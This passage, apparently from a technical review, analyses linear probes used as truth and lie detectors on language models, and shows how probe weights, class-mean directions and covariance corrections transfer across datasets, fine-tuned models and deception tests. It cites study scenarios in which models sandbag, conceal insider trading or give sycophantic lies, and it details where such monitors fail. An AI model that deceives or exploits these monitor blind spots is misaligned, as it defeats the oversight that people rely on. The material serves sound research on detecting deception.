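Like the split in the worked example, the low cosines depend partly on how each dimension is scaled. Mehrafarin and Konstas fitted the probes on standardized activations but converted the weights back to raw units before comparing them with δ. If two uncorrelated dimensions separate the classes equally well but one has ten times the standard deviation of the other, the cosine between δ and the best weights is only 0.20 in raw units, but 1 after standardization. Real activations do differ this much in scale. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer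 from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared class-mean differences between related models and found that a few dimensions with very large values dominated the cosines in raw units. For one pair of models, these cosines ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were left out, and Tsatsos declined to interpret them. The values of 0.30 and 0.23 therefore show that the weights differ greatly from δ, but not how much of the difference comes from subtracting noise that several dimensions share.

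### Cancelling or noise-fitted?

Mehrafarin and Konstas also measured stability by dividing each task's questions into five groups and fitting the probe five times, leaving out a different group each time. Between the two least similar of the five versions, the median cosine was 0.82 for Llama's weight vectors and 0.84 for Qwen's. For the patterns and the class-mean differences, it was 0.99. Any two versions share three quarters of their training questions, so versions fitted to entirely separate questions would probably agree less.

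The difference between class means is easy to estimate. The probe weights are harder to estimate because they also depend on the inverse of the covariance matrix, and inverting it magnifies errors in the directions with the least variance. Most of the tasks have 250 questions or fewer. Each question supplies many tokens, but tokens from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, so the number of independent examples is much smaller than the number of weights in a Llama probe, which is 4,096.

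The large angle could therefore come from cancelling weights or from noise-fitted ones. Two checks could separate them:

- Split-half replication. Fit the probe on two halves of the data that share no questions, remove the part along δ from each weight vector, and compare what remains. Cancelling weights should point the same way in both halves, and noise-fitted weights should not.
- Removal. Delete the component at right angles to δ and score held-out data of the same kind. If AUROC falls, the component was subtracting real noise. If it stays the same or rises, the component was useless or worse.

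Removal leaves only δ, so the second check amounts to comparing the fitted probe with a difference-of-means probe on held-out data. Mehrafarin and Konstas report held-out AUROCs for their fitted probes but not for δ. Their probes did better than chance on tasks not used in training, with average AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.63, so the weights can't be entirely fitted to noise.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) report a similar instability in a probe that does concern truth. They fitted logistic regression to activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B while the model, instructed to answer deceptively, judged factual statements. Training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00 whatever the regularization penalty. To see what the probe relied on, they expressed its weights in terms of 16,384 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation as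 a combination of a few features. Of the 30 features with the largest weights in the unpenalized fit, 23 were still in the top 30 under a weak penalty, 18 under a stronger one and 4 under the strongest. Weights fitted to noise would change like this, but noise-cancelling weights might too, because when many dimensions carry the same noise, the penalty can change which of them the probe uses to subtract it.

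Because of their result, Mehrafarin and Konstas built intervention directions from class means instead of probe weights, but stability alone didn't make a direction effective. They replaced the direction of the model's activations just before it answered with the direction of the mean of the helpful states minus half the mean of the unhelpful ones. The accuracy of Llama's immediate answers rose from 46% to 85% when they built a separate direction for each question, but stayed at 46% when they averaged these directions over a task.

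### What the covariance correction gains

*How Language Models Choose Sides* includes a test close to the removal check, also on a topic other than lying. It uses 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as "respond in JSON" and "respond in plain prose", with one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. The probe predicts from the last token of the prompt which instruction the model will follow. The study fits the difference of means δ, the covariance-corrected direction Σ⁻¹δ and logistic regression to the same data. The table below gives each method's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) at its best layer or position, and the mean absolute cosines between the directions across layers.

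| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: difference of means | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy: covariance-corrected | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy: logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy: no activations, only the type of conflict and its wording | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Cosine: difference of means and covariance-corrected | 0.022 | 0.052 | 0.031 |
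| Cosine: difference of means and logistic regression | 0.069 | 0.111 | 0.049 |
| Cosine: covariance-corrected and logistic regression | 0.296 | 0.334 | 0.367 |

In all three models, the difference of means does about as well as a classifier given only the identity of the conflict and the wording of the instructions. The covariance correction adds 16 to 21 points. Weights fitted to noise can't explain a gain like this on new examples. Memorized test examples can't explain it either, because accuracy on Llama dropped to about 0.50 when the labels were shuffled. The component at right angles to δ must therefore help classification, at least on data like the training data. One plausible source of the noise is the conflicts themselves, because a request for JSON and a request for Spanish will produce very different activations whichever instruction the model follows.

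The cosines are small. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, so the corrected direction in Llama is hardly closer to δ than a random direction. With unlimited data and equal covariances, the corrected direction and the logistic regression direction would be the same, but the last row of the table shows cosines of only about 0.3 between them. The two methods use different penalties, and the data apparently leave much of the weight vector undetermined.

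The gain from the correction doesn't carry over to other kinds of conflict. When the study fitted the corrected direction to one category of conflict and tested it on another, average accuracy was 0.50 for Qwen and 0.56 for gpt-oss, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 within a category. The cancellation may have failed, but δ itself may also differ between categories. Transfer figures for the difference of means would help to tell these apart, but the study doesn't give them.

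High accuracy didn't make the corrected direction good for steering either. On four of the conflicts, adding it to Llama's activations raised the share of coherent replies that obeyed the system prompt from 13.2% to only 15.6%. Adding the average of four logistic regression directions, one for each conflict, raised it to 53.0%. The study did not test steering with the difference of means.

### Comparing probes by their scores

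An ordinary cosine counts every direction equally, although activations vary far more along some directions than others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, estimate that their truth data, which have 8,192 dimensions, effectively vary along fewer than 100. They proposed comparing probes with the Mahalanobis cosine, which takes this into account. For two weight vectors u and v and the covariance T of all the test data, it is

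cos_T(u, v) = uᵀTv / (√(uᵀTu) √(vᵀTv))

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Two probes with very different weights get a value of 1 if their scores rise and fall together.

In the worked example, suppose that c disappears from the new data, or that x₁ and x₂ keep their variances but become uncorrelated. In both cases a refitted probe would have weights (1, 0), and its ordinary cosine with the old probe (1, −0.94) would be 0.73. But the old probe has an AUROC of 0.98 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. The Mahalanobis cosine is also higher in the first case, at 0.92 compared with 0.76, because x₂ barely varies once c is gone.

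Weight on a direction therefore does no harm if the test data barely vary along it, even if that weight puts the probe at a large angle to another probe. Some of the instability that Mehrafarin and Konstas found may be harmless for this reason. But the rule Σ⁻¹δ tends to put its largest weights on directions that barely varied in training. If new data vary more along those directions, the large weights will amplify the variation.

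### Why the Mahalanobis cosine tracks AUROC

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, proved how this measure relates to performance. Suppose that the two classes are equally common in the test data. Let s be the SNR there of a probe trained elsewhere, and let z be the SNR of the best linear probe for the test data, Σ⁻¹δ, which serves as the reference. Then the Mahalanobis cosine between the two is

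cos_T = (s/z) √[(1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4)]

When the two classes are equal in size, T = Σ + δδᵀ/4, so multiplying T by the reference weights Σ⁻¹δ gives (1 + z²/4)δ. The numerator of the cosine is then 1 + z²/4 times the gap between the classes in the transferred probe's score. The denominator is the square root of the product of the two scores' total variances. For the transferred probe, the total variance is the variance within a class times 1 + s²/4. For the reference probe, it is z²(1 + z²/4). Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives the formula.

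If the scores are normally distributed, AUROC is Φ(s/√2), as before. AUROC and the Mahalanobis cosine both rise steeply when s is near zero and flatten at similar rates as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. When z is large, Mahalanobis cosines of 0, 0.5 and 0.8 correspond to AUROCs of 0.50, 0.79 and 0.97.

Ying and colleagues tested this on 24 datasets about truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. They split each target dataset in half, used one half to fit the reference probe and estimate T, and measured the transferred probes' AUROC on the other half. The table shows R², the share of the variation in AUROC that a straight-line fit explains, for each of three similarity measures. The last column uses a version of T that keeps each dimension's variance but drops the correlations between dimensions.

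| Data and model | Mahalanobis cosine | Ordinary cosine | Mahalanobis cosine without correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Truth, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Truth, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Gender, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| General language tasks, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

They repeated the truth experiment at three other layers of the 70B model, and R² for the Mahalanobis cosine was at least 0.93 in every condition. The last column shows that a measure using only how much each dimension varies did no better, on the whole, than one that ignored variance. The measure has to account for which dimensions vary together, which also determines whether the subtraction made by a cancelling weight removes noise or adds it.

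The nearly perfect fit is less surprising given how large z was. As z grows, the formula approaches s/√(4 + s²), which is the correlation between the transferred probe's score and the true label, so the Mahalanobis cosine and AUROC end up measuring the same thing. In these experiments z was always above 20, and for truth in the 70B model it ranged from 88 to 478. Such values can't describe performance on new data, since an SNR of 3.3 is enough for an AUROC of 0.99. Ying and colleagues computed z on the half of the data used for fitting, where a reference probe with 8,192 weights and at most about 2,000 truth examples can reproduce the labels almost perfectly. Correlating another probe's scores with the reference scores on that half is therefore nearly the same as correlating them with the labels.

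The measure also needs labelled data from the target distribution to fit the reference probe, and a developer with those labels could calculate the transferred probe's AUROC directly. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that an unsupervised method might supply the reference direction. For now, the Mahalanobis cosine is more useful for understanding transfer than for predicting it in a new setting.

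The linear relationship breaks down in four situations:

- If the reference is a difference-of-means probe, R² on the truth data falls from 0.98 to 0.79. Its scores contain all the noise that a fitted probe would subtract, so agreeing with it is weaker evidence of separating the classes.
- If the covariance within each class replaces T, the cosine becomes s/z. It no longer flattens along with AUROC, and R² falls to 0.83.
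- If z is small, each dataset has its own slope. In simulations with z between 0.1 and 2, R² across all datasets was 0.67. The worked example has this problem when the two dimensions become uncorrelated. The old probe's cosine of 0.76 goes with an AUROC of only 0.69, because even the best probe there reaches only 0.75.
- If one class is rare, the slope becomes steeper. In simulations where the share of the rarer class ranged from 50% down to 0.4%, R² was 0.84. This would matter for monitoring real conversations, in which deception is presumably rare.

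### When the class direction rotates

So far δ and the weights have come from the same model. Tsatsos asked what happens to a probe when developers train the model further. The probes in this study separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so it isn't about lying either.

Tsatsos fitted logistic regression probes to four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on 800,000 examples prepared with the larger DeepSeek-R1. The main test set, XSTest, contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". The class-mean difference had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC.

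A split-half correction changed the cosines between class-mean differences by at most 0.03 in the reasoning models, so their rotation isn't an artefact of small samples. Tsatsos also built 38 other directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and most of them rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation isn't specific to harmfulness either.

Moderate rotations don't lower AUROC much, which is part of the explanation. If both classes form round clouds of equal size, a rotation by an angle θ leaves the old probe with cos θ times the available SNR. At 30 degrees that is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to 0.90. The classes were also slightly easier to separate in the successors, where newly fitted probes scored up to 0.05 higher than the base model's probe did on the base model.

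In the four reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the SNR that a newly fitted probe achieved, more than the 82% to 86% this calculation predicts. Tsatsos suggests that this is because part of the rotation is at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. The evidence is weak, because it rests on four averages and the chat models show no consistent pattern.

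Between a base model and the reasoning model, the probe weights had a cosine similarity of 0.67 to 0.77, lower than the 0.82 to 0.86 for the differences between class means. Tsatsos warns against taking the lower figures as evidence of rotation, because two regularized probes can differ even when the underlying directions agree, and the study didn't measure how much two probes fitted to the same model would differ. Mehrafarin and Konstas's results suggest they could differ substantially.

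These results show that a large change in δ need not hurt a probe when the prompts stay the same. They leave open whether cancelling weights survive a change of model better or worse than δ does, because the difference-of-means probe also transferred well, losing at most 0.03 at any layer.

Changing the prompts hurt the probes' performance much more, even when the model stayed the same. Tsatsos also tested the probes on OR-Bench, a different collection of toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. At the same layers, the base models' probes had AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.93 on XSTest but only 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench. Thresholds transferred even less well. One that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Failed cancellation may have contributed to these losses, but a classifier that used only the prompts' words also dropped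 from 0.73 to 0.64, so the new prompts were probably harder to classify or contained different cues.

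## Transfer experiments with truthfulness probes

If correlations in the noise often change between datasets, probes fitted with logistic regression or linear discriminant analysis should lose more accuracy in transfer than the class-mean difference δ. Several researchers have compared these methods on true and false statements since 2023, and they disagree about which transfers best.

### Similar accuracy, different effects on the model

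Marks and Tegmark motivated the mass-mean probe with a hypothetical case much like the worked example, in which the direction for truth overlaps with the direction for an unrelated feature. Logistic regression tilts its weights to reduce the interference, which improves classification. But they wanted to find the direction along which the model represents truth, so they regarded the tilt as a weakness.

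The experiments applied the covariance correction only within a dataset, so they can't show how the corrected probe transfers. The closest available comparison is between δ and logistic regression, which learns much the same correction.

In an early version of the paper, which used LLaMA-13B, mass-mean probes transferred slightly better on average. In the final version, which covers three sizes of LLaMA-2, they did worse than logistic regression on the 7B model and about equally well on the 13B and 70B models. On the two larger models, every method reached more than 95% accuracy on statements about Spanish vocabulary after training only on comparisons of numbers.

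The methods differed much more when Marks and Tegmark used the directions to change the model's behaviour. They asked the model whether statements such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" were true, and shifted its activations at a few tokens along each probe's direction. In the table, 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse.

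| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
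| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

We would expect the gap on the 13B model if logistic regression puts much of its weight on directions that help detection but not steering. However, Marks and Tegmark's scaling of the vectors probably exaggerates the gap. They scaled each probe's vector so that adding it to the average false statement raises the statement's score on that probe to that of the average true statement. If the probe's weights are at an angle θ to δ, the vector's length is only cos θ times that of δ, and its component along δ is only cos²θ times δ, or 18% at 65 degrees. If the model responds only to this component, an effect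 of 0.13 to 0.19 is about what the scaling alone would produce, and a longer vector might have worked much better.

An effective intervention also doesn't prove that a probe detects truth. Marks and Tegmark trained some probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes classified true and false statements poorly overall, yet on the 13B model the mass-mean probe had intervention effects of 0.70 and 0.54. They suggest this is because the true vocabulary statements were also much more probable as text.

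### Negated statements remove a cue from both probes

Early truth probes often failed on sentences containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) titled a paper *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* partly because of this failure. Marks and Tegmark proposed that a probe trained on statements about cities may pick up a feature such as how closely the two names are associated. Such a probe could classify the false statement "Paris is not in France" as true because it contains the same closely associated names as "Paris is in France".

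Suppose t is the direction for truth and f is the direction for close association. The class-mean difference is then t + f for the plain statements and t − f for the negated ones. These two differences point in nearly opposite directions if f is much larger than t, and are at right angles if t and f are equally large. Marks and Tegmark saw both patterns in LLaMA-2-13B, where the differences were opposed in early layers, then became orthogonal, and eventually aligned in later layers.

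Training on both kinds of statement averages the two differences, so f drops out of δ. This helps logistic regression and mass-mean probes alike, because f was a spurious cue in δ itself, so the improvement is not an example of noise cancellation. Association still varies within the combined dataset but no longer predicts the label. If f overlaps with t, it is now a suppressor, meaning noise that logistic regression subtracts and a mass-mean probe leaves in.

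Adding negated statements about cities to the training data improved transfer mainly to negated statements about Spanish words. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones also improved transfer, even to statements with a quite different form. But adding the "smaller than" statements made interventions on the 13B model less effective, as the table shows, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

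### Discriminant analysis transfers worse than logistic regression

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. For example, when the prompt mentioned Bob, a model might accept a sum whose first digit was one too high. They did this for eight base models and 12 datasets. They then trained probes on easy questions that mentioned Alice and tested them on hard questions that mentioned Bob, to see whether the probes still gave the correct answer when the model did not.

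The experiments measure how much of a performance gap each probe recovers. The gap runs from an AUROC of 0.53, for probes trained to predict Bob's answers, to 0.87, for probes trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The difference of means recovered 69% of this gap, logistic regression 68% and linear discriminant analysis 60%. In AUROC, the first two differ by only about 0.003, while linear discriminant analysis is about 0.03 behind.

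The difference of means and logistic regression nearly tied overall, but their ranking depended on the type of dataset. Two datasets gave unreliable results because Bob's and Alice's probes performed almost equally well on them. Of the other nine in the table, the difference of means beat logistic regression on all five that involve arithmetic and lost on all four that don't, which covered geography, science, sentiment and logical inference. The ranking also depended on the fine-tuning method. Mallen and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. When they retrained all the weights instead, logistic regression recovered 63% and the difference of means 57%.

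The best method overall was logistic regression on contrast pairs, which recovered 75%. A contrast pair consists of two copies of a question, each followed by a different possible answer. The probe receives the activations from both, so it can subtract whatever they have in common, such as topic and wording. This is also a form of noise cancellation, but it should transfer well because the two copies share a question in any dataset. The difference of means can make the same subtraction, and it also improved with contrast pairs, from 69% to 72%. Part of the gain may come from the contrast-pair probes reading a different token.

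The forum post *How well do truth probes generalise?* reports a larger comparison on a single model, Llama-2-13b-chat. It tested eight probing methods on 18 datasets and ten layers, about 1,500 probes in all. It divided each probe's accuracy on a new dataset by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. From the middle layers onwards, 36% of probes reached more than 80% of the best probe's accuracy. The most successful, a difference-of-means probe, reached 92.8% of it on average.

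Most methods, including logistic regression and the difference of means, performed similarly. Linear discriminant analysis was the exception: it did better than the difference of means on data like its training data but clearly worse on other data. Marks reported the same result in a comment on the post.

Failed cancellation should produce this pattern. The weights weren't fitted only to noise, because they improved accuracy on held-out examples from the same dataset. But logistic regression also cancels noise, so cancellation alone can't explain why only discriminant analysis transferred badly. The difference probably comes from how each method handles scarce data. Each probe in the forum post was trained on 400 questions, and the model's activations have 5,120 dimensions. With so few examples, discriminant analysis can put very large weights on directions that hardly varied in the sample,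 whereas penalized logistic regression limits the size of its weights.

The scoring method in the forum post also favoured the difference of means. For most datasets, a probe was counted as right if it scored the correct answer to a question above the wrong ones. This comparison cancels any noise that the answers to a question share, which leaves less for a cancelling weight to remove. A lie detector that scores a single response can't cancel noise this way.

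### When the honest examples include fiction

*Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?* (Levy, 2024) reports a case where logistic regression worked and the difference of means failed. Levy first built a detector for Mistral-7B from pairs of facts and lies, using the main principal component of the differences within each pair. It caught lies, but it also flagged fiction, correct reasoning and ordinary code. It reacted strongly when the model wrote a program to print "do as i say" ten times, but much less when the phrase was "hello world".

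Levy then added pairs of fiction and lies to the training data, with fiction labelled as honest. The principal-component and mass-mean probes could no longer tell lies from facts, but a logistic regression probe separated lies from both facts and fiction. Logistic regression trained on the original pairs still flagged fiction, so changing the method alone was not enough. Levy's explanation is that logistic regression is less sensitive to superficial differences between training examples, which are very large between fiction and lies.

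A small calculation shows how cancellation could produce this result. Suppose one dimension measures how far a text departs from recalling facts, and another measures how much it reads like a story. Facts are at (0, 0), lies at (1, 0) and fiction at (1, 5), and each dimension has independent noise with variance 0.1. A probe trained on only facts and lies will use only the first dimension, so it can't separate fiction from lies.

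If the honest class is half facts and half fiction, the class-mean difference δ becomes (0.5, −2.5), which mostly measures whether a text is a story. A probe along this direction separates lies from facts with an AUROC of only 0.67. The rule Σ⁻¹δ gives weights proportional to (1, −0.28) and raises this AUROC to 0.98, with average scores of 0 for facts, 1 for lies and −0.38 for fiction. Story style is not a suppressor in the strict sense, because the class means differ along it. But about 80% of the squared length of the weight vector is perpendicular to δ, and this component works by cancelling variation within the honest class.

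The same calculation predicts Levy's other main finding, that the improved probe still gave alarms on reasoning and code. Code departs from recalled facts but doesn't read like a story, so subtracting story style doesn't lower its score. If logistic regression had found a direction specific to lying, the probe should not have given alarms on code either. This evidence is only suggestive, because Levy did not examine the probe's weights and tested fiction with just 20 fictional and 20 factual prompts. Results also varied between models. Phi-3's detector rarely gave alarms on fiction or reasoning in the first place, but it also failed to react to made-up answers.

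Levy suspected that the original detector was responding to the absence of factual recall. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue more generally that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness. If that is right, the difference between the class means for facts and lies partly reflects recall rather than truthfulness, and no method of handling the noise will fix that.

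### Transfer between kinds of truth

The broadest recent evidence comes from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (February 2026), the study in which Ying and colleagues introduced the Mahalanobis cosine. They built datasets for five kinds of truth:

- definitional, such as the number of sides of a triangle
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as a valid inference
- fictional, such as who carried the One Ring
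- ethical, such as whether an action is wrong

They added two unusual kinds of lie. In the sycophantic set, a user who claims to be an expert suggests an answer, and the model abandons its earlier answer to agree. In the expectation-inverted set, the user tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement goes against the user's expectations and counts as the lie.

On Llama-3.3-70B, probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the others, but did little better than chance on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, with AUROCs of about 0.55. Probes trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

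Failed cancellation can't explain the AUROC of 0.28. If δ stays the same, a probe's average score stays higher for deceptive examples than for honest ones, however much the noise changes. With normally distributed scores, the noise can then lower AUROC towards 0.5 but not below it. The class difference must have reversed, which is unsurprising because this dataset labels true statements as lies.

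The AUROC of 0.55 is harder to interpret. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.33, and an AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to 0.18. Noise alone would explain the drop only if the spread of the scores grew 13-fold. In the worked example, even reversing the correlation increased the spread only 5.6-fold. A probe with 8,192 weights could have a larger increase, but a change in δ seems the more likely main cause.

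Ying and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the training that turns a base model into a chat model. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth reached 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70B model, but only 0.62 in the chat version. This difference appeared in two Qwen models only when the researchers made the regularization penalty 10,000 times stronger. An apparent change in how a model represents sycophancy can therefore depend on how the probe is fitted.

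A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists even though probes trained on a single dataset miss it. Pooling the data would help by removing cues that work in only one dataset and discouraging cancelling weights that rely on correlations found in only one. But a probe with thousands of weights can also combine several specialized detectors into one vector, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge. And because the pooled training set includes every kind of lie in the test, the result doesn't show that the probe would work on a new kind.

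Ying and colleagues also compared the difference of means, linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression at five layers and with three ways of handling tokens. They chose logistic regression because it had the best average AUROC across the five kinds of truth. The comparison slightly favoured it, since they had picked the five layers by how well logistic regression performed there. They then tested penalties from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁴ and settled on 10⁻⁴. If cancelling weights were a serious obstacle to transfer between these datasets, we would expect the difference of means or a much stronger penalty to have done better.

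### Shared and specific directions

To look for general and specialized truth directions, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. The first direction reached accuracies from 0.85 to 1.00 across the datasets, and the next four also did well. After removing all the directions that several datasets shared, they still found directions that worked on one dataset but had close to chance accuracy on the others.

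Finding several accurate directions at right angles to one another does not necessarily mean that the model has several truth features. This procedure removes the probe's weight vector rather than δ, so it can leave part of δ behind. The worked example has only one signal, yet removing the direction (1, −0.94) leaves a second direction with an AUROC of 0.63, whereas removing δ leaves only x₂, with an AUROC of 0.5. When the cosine between the weights and δ is 0.3, removing the weights leaves 91% of the squared length of δ.

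A second experiment avoids this problem. Ying and colleagues used LEACE, a method that removes all linear information about a label by making the class means equal. After they erased one kind of truth, new probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data, but they now transferred well to some kinds and failed completely on others, depending on what had been erased. This supports the view that different kinds of truth share some directions but also have their own.

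Ying and colleagues also tested steering on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 factual questions, measuring the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Most of the 14 specialized directions raised this ratio and the general direction lowered it, but the effects were small. On average, the log of the ratio changed by +0.05 for the specialized directions, an increase of about 5% in the ratio, and by −0.07 for the general one. They suggest that the model may not use the general direction when it answers. But all of these vectors were probe weights, so cancelling weights could also have disturbed other features. A comparison with class-mean differences would have tested this.

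### Why the rankings disagree

The results probably disagree partly because the training datasets differ in how much their examples vary in ways unrelated to truth. Marks and Tegmark deliberately kept such variation low, and the top few principal components of their simple datasets separate true from false statements. With so little noise to remove, δ is already a good probe. In the data of Ying and colleagues, true and false statements overlap along the highest-variance directions and separate only along directions with less variance. Levy's fiction added even more unrelated variation, and logistic regression did best where there was more of this noise to cancel.

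The weights also have to cancel noise in new data. Four of the five kinds of truth in the 2026 study use the same prompt, "Please tell me a fact", followed by a short claim. Much of the noise probably varies together in the same way across these datasets, so weights learned on one should still cancel noise in another. The forum post tested transfer between product reviews, exam questions and comparisons of numbers, in several formats, and the fullest covariance correction did worst there.

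This account fits the results, but rankings alone can't confirm it, because a spurious cue can produce the same pattern as failed cancellation. Suppose that truth and a cue both separate the classes by 1 in the training data, and that they lie along separate, uncorrelated dimensions. The variance is 1 along the truth dimension but only 0.1 along the cue. The class-mean difference weights them equally, while Σ⁻¹δ gives the cue ten times as much weight because it is less noisy. If the cue then stops working on new data but the noise doesn't change at all, the AUROCs are:

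| Probe | Training distribution | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Class-mean difference | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Σ⁻¹δ | 0.99 | 0.58 |

The corrected probe does better on the training distribution and worse elsewhere, as in the forum post, even though no cancellation has failed. Better transfer by δ therefore does not by itself show that cancelling weights caused the corrected probe's worse results.

A researcher can tell the two causes apart by separately measuring the two parts of the probe's signal-to-noise ratio on the new data, which are the gap between the two classes' average scores and the spread of scores within each class. The gap shrinks if a cue has stopped working, while failed cancellation leaves the gap unchanged and increases the spread. These studies report accuracy or AUROC, which combine the two parts, but anyone with the activations and labels could compute both from the same scores.

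## Transfer experiments with deception probes

Linear probes began to look promising as lie detectors largely because of results by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They fitted logistic regression probes to Llama-3.3-70B, using either pairs of honest and deceptive instructions or responses to simple roleplaying scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as concealed insider trading and sandbagging, and found AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses, although the threshold error described earlier inflated at least the roleplaying figure.

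Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried other kinds of probe. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench*, the most successful one appends the question "Was your last response deceptive?" with the answer filled in as "No", and reads the activations there. It separated honest from deceptive responses almost perfectly. Every response then ends in the same words, so the weights should have less unrelated variation to cancel.

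The same training method has done much worse on other models and other lies. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma-2-9B with the original instruction pair and tested it on ten deception datasets. Its AUROC averaged 0.689 and was 0.518 on sandbagging. The probe often flagged fiction, and it also flagged a truthful answer from a model that was playing a Boeing spokesperson and had been told it could omit damaging facts. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for lying.

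The activations contained the information needed to detect the lies, but the original probe had the wrong weights for these data. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe on part of each test dataset, it scored at least 0.993 on the rest of that dataset in nine cases out of ten.

### Choosing directions that transfer

Yoo and Skapars tested whether limiting the directions a probe could use would help it learn better weights from the same training data. They trained logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for the roleplaying responses and tested it on the other three datasets of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. When the probe could use all dimensions, its AUROC was 0.874 on insider-trading confirmations, 0.706 on insider-trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging.

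They then computed the principal components of the roleplaying activations, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the data vary along them, and kept the first 100. For each target dataset, a search built up a subset of these components one at a time:

1. Try adding each remaining component to the subset.
2. Fit a probe to the roleplaying data, using only the components in the subset.
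3. Measure its AUROC on labelled target data and keep the component that helps most.
4. Stop when no component adds more than 0.001.

Yoo and Skapars used the target labels to choose components, but the weights always came from roleplaying. They split each target dataset into five parts, searched on four and tested on the fifth, to avoid testing on the examples that guided the search. The search stopped after an average of 15 components for the reports, 8 for the confirmations and 14 for sandbagging.

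| Probe | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on roleplaying, all dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on roleplaying, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on roleplaying, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target, first 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On both of these datasets, the search closed most of the gap between the ordinary probe and a probe trained on the target itself. The confirmations provide little evidence because the ordinary probe already did well there.

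Simpler rules for choosing components did not work as well. Taking the same number of components in order of variance matched the search only on the confirmations. Taking the components with the largest weights in the roleplaying probe transferred about as well as using all dimensions. Yoo and Skapars also ranked components by their weights in a probe trained on the target, then refitted a probe to the roleplaying data using the top ones. This worked well on the reports, but on sandbagging the AUROC fell below 0.5.

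### Why leaving out components helps

Yoo and Skapars think that ordinary probes combine general features of deception with surface cues from the training data, and that a good subset of components leaves out the cues. But leaving out components could also remove cancelling weights that no longer work, or weights fitted to noise.

Principal components make it easier to see what the probe is doing, because they are uncorrelated across the training data as a whole. For linear discriminant analysis, the weight on component i is then simply

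wᵢ ∝ δᵢ / vᵢ

where δᵢ is the gap between the class means along that component and vᵢ is its variance. Penalized logistic regression follows this rule only roughly. Under the rule, leaving out some components doesn't change the relative weights of the others, so choosing a subset amounts to deleting terms from the score.

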